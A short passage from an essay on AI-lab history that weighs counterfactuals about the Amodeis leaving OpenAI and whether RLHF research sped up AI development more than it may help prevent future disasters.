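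It is also impossible to know what would have happened in 2021 and 2022 if the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI. They might have persuaded Altman to test ChatGPT for longer, or lost that argument as well and kept improving OpenAI's models. Without Anthropic, one fewer company would have been racing, but OpenAI would have kept some of its best researchers and might have moved faster.

The benefits are even harder to measure than the harms. Christiano can roughly estimate the acceleration in days because there are figures for investment and computing. If RLHF taught researchers something that prevents a disaster in 2030, people will still disagree about whether the disaster would have happened without it.
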